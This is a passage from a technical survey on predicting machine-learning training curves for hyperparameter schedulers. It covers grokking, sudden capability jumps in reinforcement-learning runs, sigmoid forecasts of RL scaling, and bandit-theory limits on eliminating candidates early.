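Extrapolating validation loss instead of accuracy would have made the forecast worse, because the loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall again. The run therefore appeared to be getting worse while it was on its way to a perfect score. Training loss would have helped little, since the model had fitted the training data almost from the start. This jump is the hardest of those described here for a scheduler that uses only scores.

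Power and colleagues chose that example to show how extreme the delay can be, and they ran it without weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small. In their other experiments, weight decay improved generalisation more than any other technique they tried. Having less data also lengthened the delay considerably. On a related task, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of all the equations, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the training and validation curves stayed much closer together.

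For one of the more complicated operations, the model did not generalise within the step limit even when it trained on 95% of the equations.

Baherwani and colleagues call the jumps in the Pythia models and the artificial attention tasks "abrupt learning", meaning a sudden drop in training loss. Before the drop, the model can't do the task even on its training data. Grokking differs because the model has already fitted its training data when it learns a solution that works on new data.

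It is less clear how often grokking matters in practice. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker than on arithmetic. Du and colleagues note that language models usually underfit their pretraining data as a whole, though they may already fit certain patterns in it. Grokking seems more likely when training for a long time on a small dataset than when pretraining a large language model.

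### Choosing a score that shows progress

A developer can remove jumps that come from exact-match scoring by giving the scheduler partial-credit scores, the loss on the correct answers, or results from more test questions. But the finer score may not be the one that matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and that it isn't clear whether anyone can predict this result from the smoother score. It also suggests that the smooth score may be chosen with hindsight, because researchers tend to find it only after the jump has happened.

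The second objection is less serious for a scheduler, which can record several scores from the start. The first applies even if the scheduler only has to rank candidates. Suppose two candidates both get 95% of tokens right on 20-token answers. If the first makes its errors independently, it gets 36% of answers completely right, while the second gets 95% completely right if all its errors are in one answer out of 20, where every token is wrong. Loss or partial credit can help a scheduler decide to continue training a candidate during a plateau, but the final choice should use the score that matters.

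A finer score won't remove a jump like Pythia's, because the probability itself jumps. Testing on many examples can still help, because Baherwani and colleagues found that examples of the same task often jump at different times. If 1,000 questions jump independently at times spread evenly over a run, the average score rises in an almost straight line. They cite a similar explanation for why total pretraining loss falls so smoothly, which is that it averages over a very large number of separate skills. But averaging won't smooth the curve when all the questions depend on one missing ability, such as using the answer format, because the scores then stay flat and rise together.

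Total loss rarely plateaus, but it may give no information about a particular capability. Across the 80 seeds in Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiment, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while the loss on MMLU formed clusters. A scheduler that ranked those runs by training loss would have had little chance of identifying which ones had learned the task.

### Separating luck from design

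Most schedulers run each candidate with one seed, and most surrogates treat the differences between seeds as modest noise around a typical curve. When runs fall into two clusters, there may be no typical curve. If two runs with identical settings finish at 0 and 100, such a surrogate will forecast about 50 for a third, a score that hardly any run gets. Because it expects similar candidates to score similarly, it will also lower its forecasts for a whole region of good settings after one unlucky run.

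Suppose that design X makes the jump within its budget in 60% of runs and design Y in 40%, and that successful runs of both score the same. With one seed each, X scores higher 36% of the time, Y scores higher 16%, and the other 48% are ties in which both succeed or both fail. Nearly 50 runs of each design are needed for the expected difference between their success rates to be twice its standard error.

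Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the search. If the developer only wants one good model, a lucky run of Y is worth as much as a run of X. Extra seeds are a sensible use of compute in that case, since three runs of Y have a 78% chance of at least one success. But developers often use small runs to choose the design for a single large one. A lucky seed from a small run doesn't help there because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

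## Can a reinforcement-learning run be judged from its early part?

A developer can forecast the rest of a reinforcement-learning run quite well once the run is past the steep part of its curve, provided that training stays stable and the score averages many problems of varied difficulty. Before that point, the curve gives little information about its ceiling. If the model entirely lacks the skill being trained, the score may stay near zero for hundreds of steps and then climb to almost 100%, or it may never rise.

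The runs discussed here train language models on problems whose answers software can check. At each step, the model writes a group of answers to each problem in a batch, and the software rewards the correct ones. The update makes answers more likely if they scored above their group's average and less likely if below. When every answer in a group fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

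### A forecast from half a run

The best evidence that early forecasts work comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) to compare recipes, which are complete sets of choices about the algorithm, batch size, numerical precision and so on. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the pass rate was the share of correct answers.

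They fit each curve with a sigmoid:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_C is the pass rate after compute C, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, so A − R_0 is the total gain the run would make with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around the midpoint.

Their best recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. For the largest run, they fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the curve up to 45,000.

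The choice of formula mattered a lot. On the largest run, the sigmoid fitted to the first half put the ceiling at a pass rate of 0.645, close to the 0.655 from a later fit to the whole run. A power law fitted to almost the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Deep Power Laws, the surrogate described earlier, uses a formula of the same form, so it might well have made the same mistake.

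Khatri and colleagues also found recipes that led early and lost later, and forecasts are most useful in such cases. Small batches looked better at first, but larger ones reached a higher ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but delayed the curve's midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. By the fitted curves, the run with short answers has made 79% of its gain at 5,000 GPU-hours and the run with long answers only 18%, so successive halving at that point would drop the better recipe.

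Most recipes had fitted ceilings too close together to rank. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error. When they undid one ScaleRL design choice at a time, nearly all the ceilings fell within that margin, and the variants differed mainly in speed.

A ceiling estimated for one recipe may not apply to a slightly different one either. Using higher numerical precision in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early comparison, but removing this change from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model.

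### How much was left to forecast

These runs were well past their midpoints when the forecasts began. Putting the published parameters into the formula shows how much of the total gain each run had already made:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Fitted up to | Gain made by then | Checked up to | Gain made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard | 2,542 | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
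| ScaleRL, large batches | 10,909 | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| ScaleRL on Scout | 4,242 | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

The forecasts therefore covered only the last 5% to 8% of the gain, less than 6 percentage points of pass rate in every case. They are still useful for showing that doubling the compute will bring only a few more points, and the power-law fit was wrong about this. But predicting the ceiling while a run is still near the bottom of its curve is a different task.

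Khatri and colleagues also exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits. This period covers about one pass through the training problems. During that pass, the reward rises almost in a straight line, and less stable recipes often stall or stray from the sigmoid. On the largest run, including those hours did not change the forecast ceiling of 0.645. The exclusion has more effect on short runs. They compared most design choices at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so excluding the first 1,500 leaves around 15 evaluations for estimating three parameters.

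### Why a flat start can't fix the ceiling

When C is far below C_mid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the gain is approximately

(A − R_0) × (C/C_mid)^B.

The total gain and the midpoint now appear only in the ratio (A − R_0)/C_mid^B. We can estimate B and this ratio from the early curve, but not the total gain and the midpoint separately. For example, if B = 2, quadrupling the total gain and doubling the midpoint leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

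Suppose one run will eventually gain 0.6 with its midpoint at 10 units of compute, and another will gain 0.15 with its midpoint at 5. Both have B = 2. The table gives their gains in percentage points:

| Compute | Run with total gain 0.6 | Run with total gain 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 |
| 20 | 48 | 14 |
| 50 | 58 | 15 |

The two runs differ by less than 0.02 points at C = 1. Even with 16,000 answers per evaluation, as in the ScaleRL experiments, random variation in the answers gives each pass rate a standard error of up to 0.4 points. The difference is therefore too small to detect at C = 1, and it is still too small at C = 2. It is obvious by C = 5, but the weaker run has reached its midpoint by then.

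More frequent evaluations would reduce the noise but wouldn't help much while the exact curves are this close. A surrogate has to get the ceiling from somewhere else, such as a prior or the finished curves of similar candidates.

### Runs that break down

The sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so it can't forecast a collapse. Khatri and colleagues claim predictable curves only for stable recipes, and several of the recipes they tried were unstable. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's published recipe after about 6,000. In both cases, a growing share of answers were cut off at the length limit. Performance usually deteriorated once this share reached 10% to 15%, so tracking it gives a warning that the pass rate alone would not.

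A run can look healthy for a long time before it fails. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model whose reward rose steadily over the first 2,800 steps. When they tested variations of the method on a 104-billion-parameter model, one variant collapsed within about 800 steps and another around step 2,700. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights computed slightly different probabilities for the same text, and the reward crashed as the discrepancy grew. A developer who fitted a sigmoid to the first half of the longer run's reward curve would have seen no sign of the coming collapse.

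### A test on other kinds of problem

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the sigmoid with a different model and a wider range of problems. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths in one run and on maths with some coding in another. They fitted curves to the results up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute covered by the fit.

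A log-linear formula assumes that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Up to step 200, this formula and the sigmoid both fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the maths run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run that included coding levelled off and the sigmoid tracked its average score better. A developer at step 200 would therefore have had two good fits with different forecasts, and the better formula depended on the training data.

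The two formulas look alike over a short range of compute. A sigmoid with B = 1.7 makes 26% of its total gain in the doubling of compute just before the midpoint and another 26% in the doubling just after it, so over those two doublings it looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The next doubling adds only 15%, which puts the curve below that line.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, over a limited range, both formulas closely approximate a simplified model of reinforcement learning. A good fit within that range is therefore weak evidence for either formula.

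The forecasts were reliable on maths benchmarks but much less so on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had mostly forecast scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Developers often care more about other tasks, and a smooth curve on the training domain doesn't guarantee a smooth one elsewhere. The test covers only two runs of one base model, too few to show how often each formula forecasts best.

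### 450 steps near zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a run whose early part is misleading. The study adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

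Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fully correct programs remained extremely rare.

A second stage started from this partly trained model and again rewarded only full solutions. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly every puzzle. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 answers each, so the plateau lasted almost 350,000 answers.

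The forecasts discussed so far would have failed with either measure. A fit to the partial score would have correctly predicted little improvement from more training on that reward, but not what the partly trained model could do under the other reward. A fit to the success rate during the 450 steps would have had almost no signal to extrapolate from.

But waiting is not always worthwhile. On a harder family, PREPEND, the partial-score curve had much the same shape, rising a little and then levelling off, but the success rate stayed at zero throughout training.

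The length of the plateau also depended on the training recipe. When Sun and colleagues reused the model's earlier successful answers in later steps, the jump came sooner, but performance then climbed more slowly.

Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking, although here, unlike in supervised grokking, even the training reward stayed close to zero until the jump.

### Runs that never see a correct answer

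*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied runs in which the starting model never produces a correct answer. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved it.

The researchers tried a standard algorithm and three methods meant to help when correct answers are rare. Two of the three reward useful intermediate steps, and the third encourages varied answers. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. The two that reward intermediate steps were slower, so the researchers ran them for about five times as long, but the success rate was still zero. All four methods worked on a small graph with three branches, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

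The methods that credit intermediate steps failed because they judge a step by how much it changes the chance that a continuation will succeed, and that chance stays at zero if every continuation fails. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried judging steps with stronger models that could solve the hard graphs. This provided a signal, but training still failed, probably because those models solved the task too differently from the weaker model.

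Making half of the training problems easier, by using graphs with five branches and five nodes per branch, let the same standard algorithm eventually learn the hard task.

Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. On graphs with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. On graphs with only two nodes per branch, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model had learned the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. On a plot of average reward, such a run could be mistaken for a successful one nearing its maximum.

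### A theorem about the wait

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove when a mixture of easy and hard problems leads to a long plateau. In their model, a problem consists of L operations that a small transformer must apply in the right order. The transformer can already carry out each operation but has to learn which one comes next. It gets a reward only if the final result is right.

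If the transformer chooses each step correctly with a margin Δ over chance, its success rate on problems of length L is roughly Δ^L, as with exact-match scoring. Raising the margin from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from 59% to 95% on problems with 5 steps, and from 0.9% to 64% on problems with 45. (This assumes the same margin for both lengths, although in the full model it is lower for longer problems.) But here the transformer also learns from the all-or-nothing score, so plotting a finer score would reveal hidden progress but would not make the success rate rise sooner.

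The training mixture contains problems of several lengths, each R times as long as the one before. Huang and colleagues call a length visible when its success rate reaches 1%, and mastered when it reaches 99%. They prove two results about the time between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next:

- If R is large, the wait is proportional to (L_max/η) × d^(c−1), apart from logarithmic factors. Here L_max is the greatest length, η is the learning rate, d is the number of possible states, and c is a constant that describes the transformer's existing skill. Once the next length is visible, mastering it takes at most about (L_max/η) × L steps, where L is that length.
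- If R is a moderate constant, such as 2, the wait is shorter by a factor of at least d^(c²/(c+R)), again apart from logarithmic factors.

With d = 100, c = 3 and a next length of 20, the plateau in the large-gap case would be about 500 times as long as the rise that follows it. Doubling the length each time instead would make the plateau about 4,000 times shorter. These figures only illustrate the formulas, since the theorem holds for large d and doesn't specify the constants.

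Short problems keep improving the shared skill even after their own scores are almost perfect, but their learning signal shrinks as their errors disappear. If the next problems are much longer, the margin must become extremely high before the longer ones produce a useful signal, so the last part of the improvement is very slow. With smaller gaps in length, the longer problems begin to contribute while the shorter ones still provide a useful signal.

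Experiments with real language models fit this account. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers of equal length. The model exceeded 90% within 100 steps when trained only on three- or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training data mixed every length from three to nine digits, the model learned successively longer numbers. When the data included only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for a long time between lengths, and the model stayed at zero on the longest numbers.

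The theorem implies that the jump will eventually come, but in the multiplication runs with large gaps, it had not appeared for the longest numbers after 1,000 steps. The theorem also covers only one source of difficulty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may also require rare skills that easy ones never exercise, in which case mastering the easy problems might not help at all.

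### How both can be true

As in pretraining, a smooth average can hide jumps on individual problems. The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues use has the same form as the log-logistic distribution, which gives the share of events that have happened by a given time. If each problem switches abruptly from unsolved to solved, and the switching times follow this distribution, the average pass rate follows the sigmoid exactly. With the parameters of the largest ScaleRL run, half of the switches would come between about 5,700 and 20,800 GPU-hours.

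On this reading, the asymptote is a forecast about problems like those that have already switched. A ceiling of 0.645 leaves about a third of the held-out problems unsolved, and the fit doesn't rule out a later jump on some of them. Sun and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that average over mixed problems, because a small group of very hard ones hardly affects the average.

Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in maths, that training raised the average success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts.

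Sometimes the average itself jumps. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 programming problems from six families, all requiring simulations of bouncing objects. Although the model could already solve some of them, the average success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%, presumably because most of the problems needed the same working code for collisions.

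The starting success rate determines whether there is anything to learn from. In the standard ScaleRL runs, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, each step used 48 problems with 16 answers each. A problem contributes only if its answers include both successes and failures. If every problem had the same success rate, the number contributing would be:

| Success rate per answer | Share of problems contributing | Contributing problems |
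|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 47 per step |
| 1% | 15% | 7 per step |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 per step |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | one every 13 steps |

Khatri and colleagues had trained their model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, and its reward started rising almost at once. The path-finding model, by contrast, started with a success rate of exactly zero. While the rate stayed at zero, the task reward provided no learning signal, so another increment of training could help only if the model happened to produce a correct answer. A success rate of 0.1% would look almost the same on a plot of the pass rate, but the model would already be learning from nearly one problem per step.

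Changing the reward can move a run from one regime to the other. Training with partial credit made it possible for the model to then learn the HAS puzzles from a reward for full solutions, but on the PREPEND puzzles partial credit produced no full solutions. A scheduler that treats the reward as fixed can't predict the effect of changing it. The two stages of the HAS run have different learning curves, and the end of the first gives little indication of how the second will develop.

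## What can any scheduler guarantee if curves may jump?

If a flat curve may jump at any time, no scheduler can guarantee a result close to the best possible, because a candidate that is about to jump has the same scores so far as one that never will. A scheduler can eliminate candidates without any risk of losing the best one if every curve is concave, though it may need a lot of training to do so. The proofs apply to every possible rule, so a better surrogate can't overcome these limits unless it adds knowledge that the scores don't contain.

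### Bandits that improve when chosen

These results come from the theory of multi-armed bandits. A player chooses among several options, called arms, and collects a reward from each arm they pull, learning about an arm only by pulling it. In the classic problem, each arm's average reward is fixed, whereas in a rising bandit, an arm's reward grows with the number of pulls and no gain is larger than the one before. For scheduling, each arm is a candidate, each pull is one increment of training, and the reward is the score after that increment. An arm doesn't change while nobody pulls it, just as a candidate doesn't change while its run is paused.

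Regret is the gap between what the player achieved and what someone who knew every curve in advance would have achieved with the same number of pulls, T. It can be calculated from the total reward over all pulls or from only the best score reached, and the two results can differ greatly. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per pull doesn't shrink as the search gets longer.

### Eliminating a candidate safely

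On a concave curve, the latest gain limits all later ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits*, turned this into an elimination rule. If a candidate scores r(n) after n increments, its score after t increments satisfies

r(t) ≤ r(n) + (t − n) × [r(n) − r(n − 1)],

and it can't exceed a perfect score either. Their rule gives every remaining candidate one increment per round. It eliminates a candidate once this upper limit on its final score is no higher than the score another candidate already has. Scores never fall in a rising bandit, so the eliminated candidate could not have finished ahead.

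The table applies the rule to the four invented candidates from the start, with each limit calculated for the end of a 10-increment run.

| Candidate | Eliminated after increment | Score then | Upper limit on final score | Leader's score | Actual final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 10 | 10 | 52 | 84 |
| C | 4 | 41 | 59 | 62 | 45 |
| A | 7 | 66 | 69 | 70 | 66 |

The rule is right about C and A, which are concave, but wrong about D, whose final score is 74 points above its supposed maximum. D's latest gain is zero, so that maximum equals its current score, and the rule eliminates it at the first opportunity.

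Safe elimination is also slow. The search needs 23 increments to finish B, the best of the concave candidates. With the original budget of 16, it would end with A at 64 and B at 61, slightly worse than the 66 reached by favoring the early leader. Li and colleagues prove that the regret in the best score is at most the gain that the best candidate misses because increments went to its rivals before the rule could eliminate them.

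In their application, an arm is a whole hyperparameter search for one type of learning algorithm, a pull is one more trial, and the reward is the best validation accuracy found so far. That accuracy can't fall, but it needn't be concave, so they suggest replacing the latest gain with the average of the last few. This helps with small irregularities, but on a plateau longer than the averaging window, the average gain is still zero.

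Their guarantee for the averaged version excludes plateaus too. It assumes that the real curve lies below a concave curve that approaches the same final level, and that the gap between the two keeps shrinking quickly enough. During a plateau before a jump, the real curve is flat while the concave one stays level or rises, so the gap can't shrink.

### Two cases that look the same

Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, prove how much a player can lose when rewards never fall but needn't be concave. They consider two arms, no noise, and a limit γ_max on how much an arm can gain from one pull. For every possible policy, there is a pair of arms on which its regret in total reward is at least

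⌊γ_max × T / 12⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The proof uses two cases. In both, the first arm gives a reward of 1/2 on every pull. In case A, the second arm gives 0 for its first T/3 pulls and 1 on every pull after that. In case B, the second arm always gives 0. With T = 300, the best plan in case A is to pull the second arm throughout, for a total reward of 200. In case B, the best plan is to pull the first arm throughout, for a total of 150.

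Both cases produce the same rewards until the player has pulled the second arm more than 100 times, so any policy must behave the same way in both until then. Let n be the number of times the policy pulls the first arm during the first 100 pulls.

- In case A, those n pulls delay the jump. Even if the policy then switches to the second arm for good, it loses at least n/2.
- In case B, the other 100 − n pulls earned nothing when they could each have earned 1/2, so the policy loses at least 50 − n/2.

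The two losses add up to 50, so at least one of them is 25 or more, which is T/12. A deterministic policy does worse on this pair of cases, because it must either wait for the jump or not, and the wrong choice gives a loss of at least 50. A policy that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to wait has an expected loss of about 25 in both cases, so no policy can do much better.

A tight limit on each gain wouldn't solve the problem in a long search. An arm that can gain at most 0.01 per pull can still climb from 0 to 1 in 100 pulls, a negligible delay if T is 100,000. The formula seems to imply otherwise because Fiandri and colleagues cover smaller values of γ_max by scaling down all the rewards in the example.

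### Concavity alone is not enough

Fiandri and colleagues also prove that every policy has a regret of at least ⌊T/64⌋ on some pair of arms, even when both curves are concave.

This time the second arm's reward rises linearly, by 1/T per pull. In one case it levels off at 1/2 after T/2 pulls, and in the other it continues to 1. The arm's average reward over T pulls is 3/8 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. The first arm gives a constant 7/16, halfway between the two, so committing to the wrong arm loses 1/16 per pull on average. The cases are identical for the first T/2 pulls of the second arm. Over that stretch, the policy's losses in the two cases total at least T/32, so one of them is at least T/64.

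A straight line is just barely concave. The upper limit from the latest gain is still correct, but it allows the line to keep rising to 1, so it can't justify dropping the arm until the line bends.

Learning becomes possible if gains shrink fast enough. Fiandri and colleagues give an algorithm that always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic forecast, using much the same limit as the elimination rule. If the gain from an arm's n-th pull is never more than n^(−c), with c above 1, and there is no noise, the regret grows at most like T^(1/c), apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, making a search 100 times as long multiplies the bound by about 10 if c = 2 and by about 66 if c = 1.1, compared with 100 for a bound proportional to T. If c is 1 or less, the bound is no better than proportional to T.

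Fiandri and colleagues prove that when rewards are noisy, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T^(2/3), however quickly the gains shrink. Their algorithm nearly matches that rate if c is above 1.5.

Power-law curves, such as those that Deep Power Laws fits, satisfy the condition in the long run because a loss of the form p + q·b^(−r) has gains that shrink like b^(−(r + 1)). Jumps violate it. For example, a rise of 0.7 on the hundredth pull is 7,000 times the largest gain that c = 2 allows at that point.

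*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) instead measures performance by the ratio of the best arm's total reward to the total the algorithm collects. Earlier work had shown that with k concave arms, this ratio can be of order k for any deterministic algorithm and of order √k for any randomised one. For 81 candidates, √k is 9, so even a good randomised algorithm may collect only about a ninth of the best arm's total, ignoring constants.

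Blum and colleagues improve on this for curves that rise quickly at the start. Any concave curve that starts at or above zero has at least half its final score halfway through the run. They make the stronger assumption that after a fraction x of the run, every curve has at least x^β of its final score, for some β below 1. With β = 0.5, a candidate must have at least half its final score after a quarter of the run, and the ratio for 81 candidates falls from order 9 to about 4.

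Their algorithm tries the candidates in random order and continues each one while its score stays above a rising threshold of the same shape. If the true β is unknown, they show how to tune the threshold on complete curves from earlier searches. None of this helps a late jumper such as candidate D, which would need a score of at least 42 at its fifth increment to meet even the basic condition for a concave curve but scores only 10.

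### When only the final model counts

Total reward suits a recommender system that earns money with every suggestion, but a developer mostly wants one good model at the end. That goal changes the result in the two-arm example. If the player is judged by the best score, they can spend a third of the budget waiting for the second arm to jump. If it doesn't, they can return to the first arm and still finish with 1/2. Regret is zero whether or not the second arm jumps.

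But this escape works only when there is one candidate to wait for. Suppose one ordinary candidate scores 0.5 immediately and 80 others start at 0. One of the 80, chosen at random, jumps to 1 just after it has received a third of the total budget, and the rest stay at 0. (This variation is invented, but it uses the same reasoning as the proof above.) The budget is enough to wait for two of the 80. All 80 look the same until the jump, so no scheduler can find the right one more than 2.5% of the time, and the average shortfall is at least 0.4875. A hedge like Hyperband's most cautious schedule gives a few candidates a long enough run, but it provides no way to identify which candidate will jump.

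Bandit theorists call this goal best-arm identification. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2024), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, study it for concave curves with noisy scores. After T pulls, the player must recommend the arm that would have the highest expected reward if all T pulls had gone to it. The paper measures the probability of recommending the wrong arm and the simple regret, which is the gap between what the best arm would reach with the whole budget and what the recommended arm has actually reached. A search can therefore pick the right candidate and still have a high simple regret because it gave that candidate too little training.

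One of their algorithms resembles successive halving but drops one arm at a time. At each cut, it averages each arm's most recent scores and drops the arm with the lowest average. With K arms, it makes K − 1 cuts and recommends the one that remains. Once the budget is large enough, the probability of error falls exponentially as the budget grows.

"Large enough" is a demanding condition because it requires the best arm to be nearly flat already at every cut. The arm's recent gain per pull, multiplied by the entire budget, must be no more than half its eventual lead over the closest rival that the cut has to rank below it. Candidate D shows how this check could mislead when a curve isn't concave. D's gain is zero throughout its plateau, so the condition appears to hold when D's score is furthest from its final value.

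Some minimum budget is unavoidable even with concave curves and no noise. Mussi and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are curves on which it does no better than a random guess unless

T ≥ Σ (1 / (8Δ_i))^(1/(β − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the arms except the best, Δ_i is how far arm i finishes behind the best, and β here is the rate at which gains shrink, so that the n-th gain is at most (β − 1) × n^(−β). The proof again relies on curves that coincide at first. Each losing arm follows the path of a potential winner before it levels off, and the algorithm has to train it far enough to see that happen.

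With 81 arms and β = 1.5, for example, the minimum is 500 pulls if the other 80 arms all finish 0.05 behind the best, but 12,500 if they finish 0.01 behind. This is a worst case, and real curves often differ from one another from the start. Still, it suggests that a developer should accept a nearly best candidate, because certainty about the last percentage point can take 25 times as many pulls.

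Mussi and colleagues also simulated five arms with very little noise. One arm was best for budgets up to 185 pulls, and another was best for larger budgets. At the smaller budgets, all the algorithms they tested chose the wrong arm more than 20% of the time. The algorithm that drops one arm at a time needed more than 1,000 pulls to get its error rate below 5%. A second algorithm, which adds an optimistic forecast based on recent gains, consistently chose the right arm soon after 185 pulls, but it had used so many pulls on the losing arms that its simple regret was large.

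### When to end the search

A fixed budget doesn't settle whether the last increments were worth running. Vu and colleagues try to maximise the best score minus a penalty λ for every increment. Their basic rule, expected-improvement stopping, trains the candidate whose next score has the highest expected improvement, and ends the search when no candidate's expected improvement exceeds λ.

If the surrogate's forecasts are correct, the rule has two guarantees. On average, it does at least as well as stopping immediately. It also can't go on indefinitely, because the expected number of further increments is at most the remaining room for improvement divided by the penalty λ. With a best score of 0.6 out of 1 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 400 increments.

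The basic rule is right to stop if no further increment could lead to a situation in which it would continue. Otherwise it may stop too early, because it ignores option value, the worth of the later decisions that an increment makes possible. It stops too early whenever some candidate's option value is greater than the shortfall λ − EI, where EI is that candidate's expected improvement.

Vu and colleagues illustrate this with an example that amounts to a small capability jump. The best score so far is 0, each increment costs 1/8, and there is one candidate. Its next score will be 0, and the score after that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The next increment has no expected improvement, so the rule stops. But two increments would cost 1/4 in total and raise the expected best score by 1/2, for a net gain of 1/4.

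A second example involves no plateau. One of three candidates will score 1 and the others 0, and the best score so far is 1/2. Training any one of them improves the best score by 1/6 in expectation, which is less than the penalty of 1/5. A fourth candidate can't beat the current best, but its next score shows which of the three is the good one. Training the fourth candidate and then the good one raises the best score by 1/2, for a total penalty of 2/5. A surrogate that forecasts each curve separately would miss this.

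Their correction looks two steps ahead. When the basic rule would stop, it takes a promising candidate and calculates

EI now − λ + the average of max(0, best EI afterwards − λ).

The average is over the possible results of the first increment, and the best EI afterwards may belong to a different candidate. If a guaranteed lower bound on this quantity is positive, the scheduler trains the candidate for one increment and reassesses. Under the surrogate, the correction can never reduce the expected result. It solves both examples above but can miss later jumps. If the possible jump in the first example came on the third increment instead of the second, continuing would still be worth 1/8, but the scheduler would stop because the first two increments bring no expected improvement.

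Vu and colleagues tested the correction on recorded curves from LCBench, PD1 and ODBench (a set of nine object-detection tasks). They ran 50 searches, each with 32 candidates, for every combination of task and penalty. The table shows how much the correction changed the final result (score minus penalties), in percentage points, for four of the seven penalties. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

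| Penalty per increment | LCBench | PD1 | ODBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.003 | +0.135 | +0.106* |
| 0.02 | −0.001 | +0.358* | +0.089 |
| 0.1 | −0.038* | +0.064 | +0.046 |
| 1 | −0.071 | +0.129 | −0.018 |

The largest gain is about a third of a percentage point. The significant gains occur at low penalties because there is more to gain from continuing there. On LCBench, the correction did significant harm at three of the seven penalties, so the surrogate must have been wrong about the value of continuing. Vu and colleagues set its parameters in advance, without fitting it to any curves.

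They also solved 840 smaller versions of the stopping decision exactly, each with three candidates and at most two more increments per candidate. Stopping was optimal in 72.5% of them and lost less than the cost of one increment in 89.8%.

These results are reassuring about ordinary curves but hardly relevant to jumps. Like the 2014 freeze-thaw kernel, the surrogates in these tests assign almost no probability to a late jump, so looking further ahead with them would not reveal one. The reduced versions also ignore anything more than a few increments ahead.

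With ifBO's surrogate, FT-PFN, and a penalty of 0.1 points, the basic rule stopped after an average of 47 increments on LCBench, 66 on PD1 and 36 on ODBench, compared with ifBO's budget of 300. Its best scores were 1.8, 2.6 and 4.0 points lower than ifBO's, respectively. It scored higher than ifBO after penalties, but ifBO was not designed to save increments.

### Waiting for a jump that is certain to come

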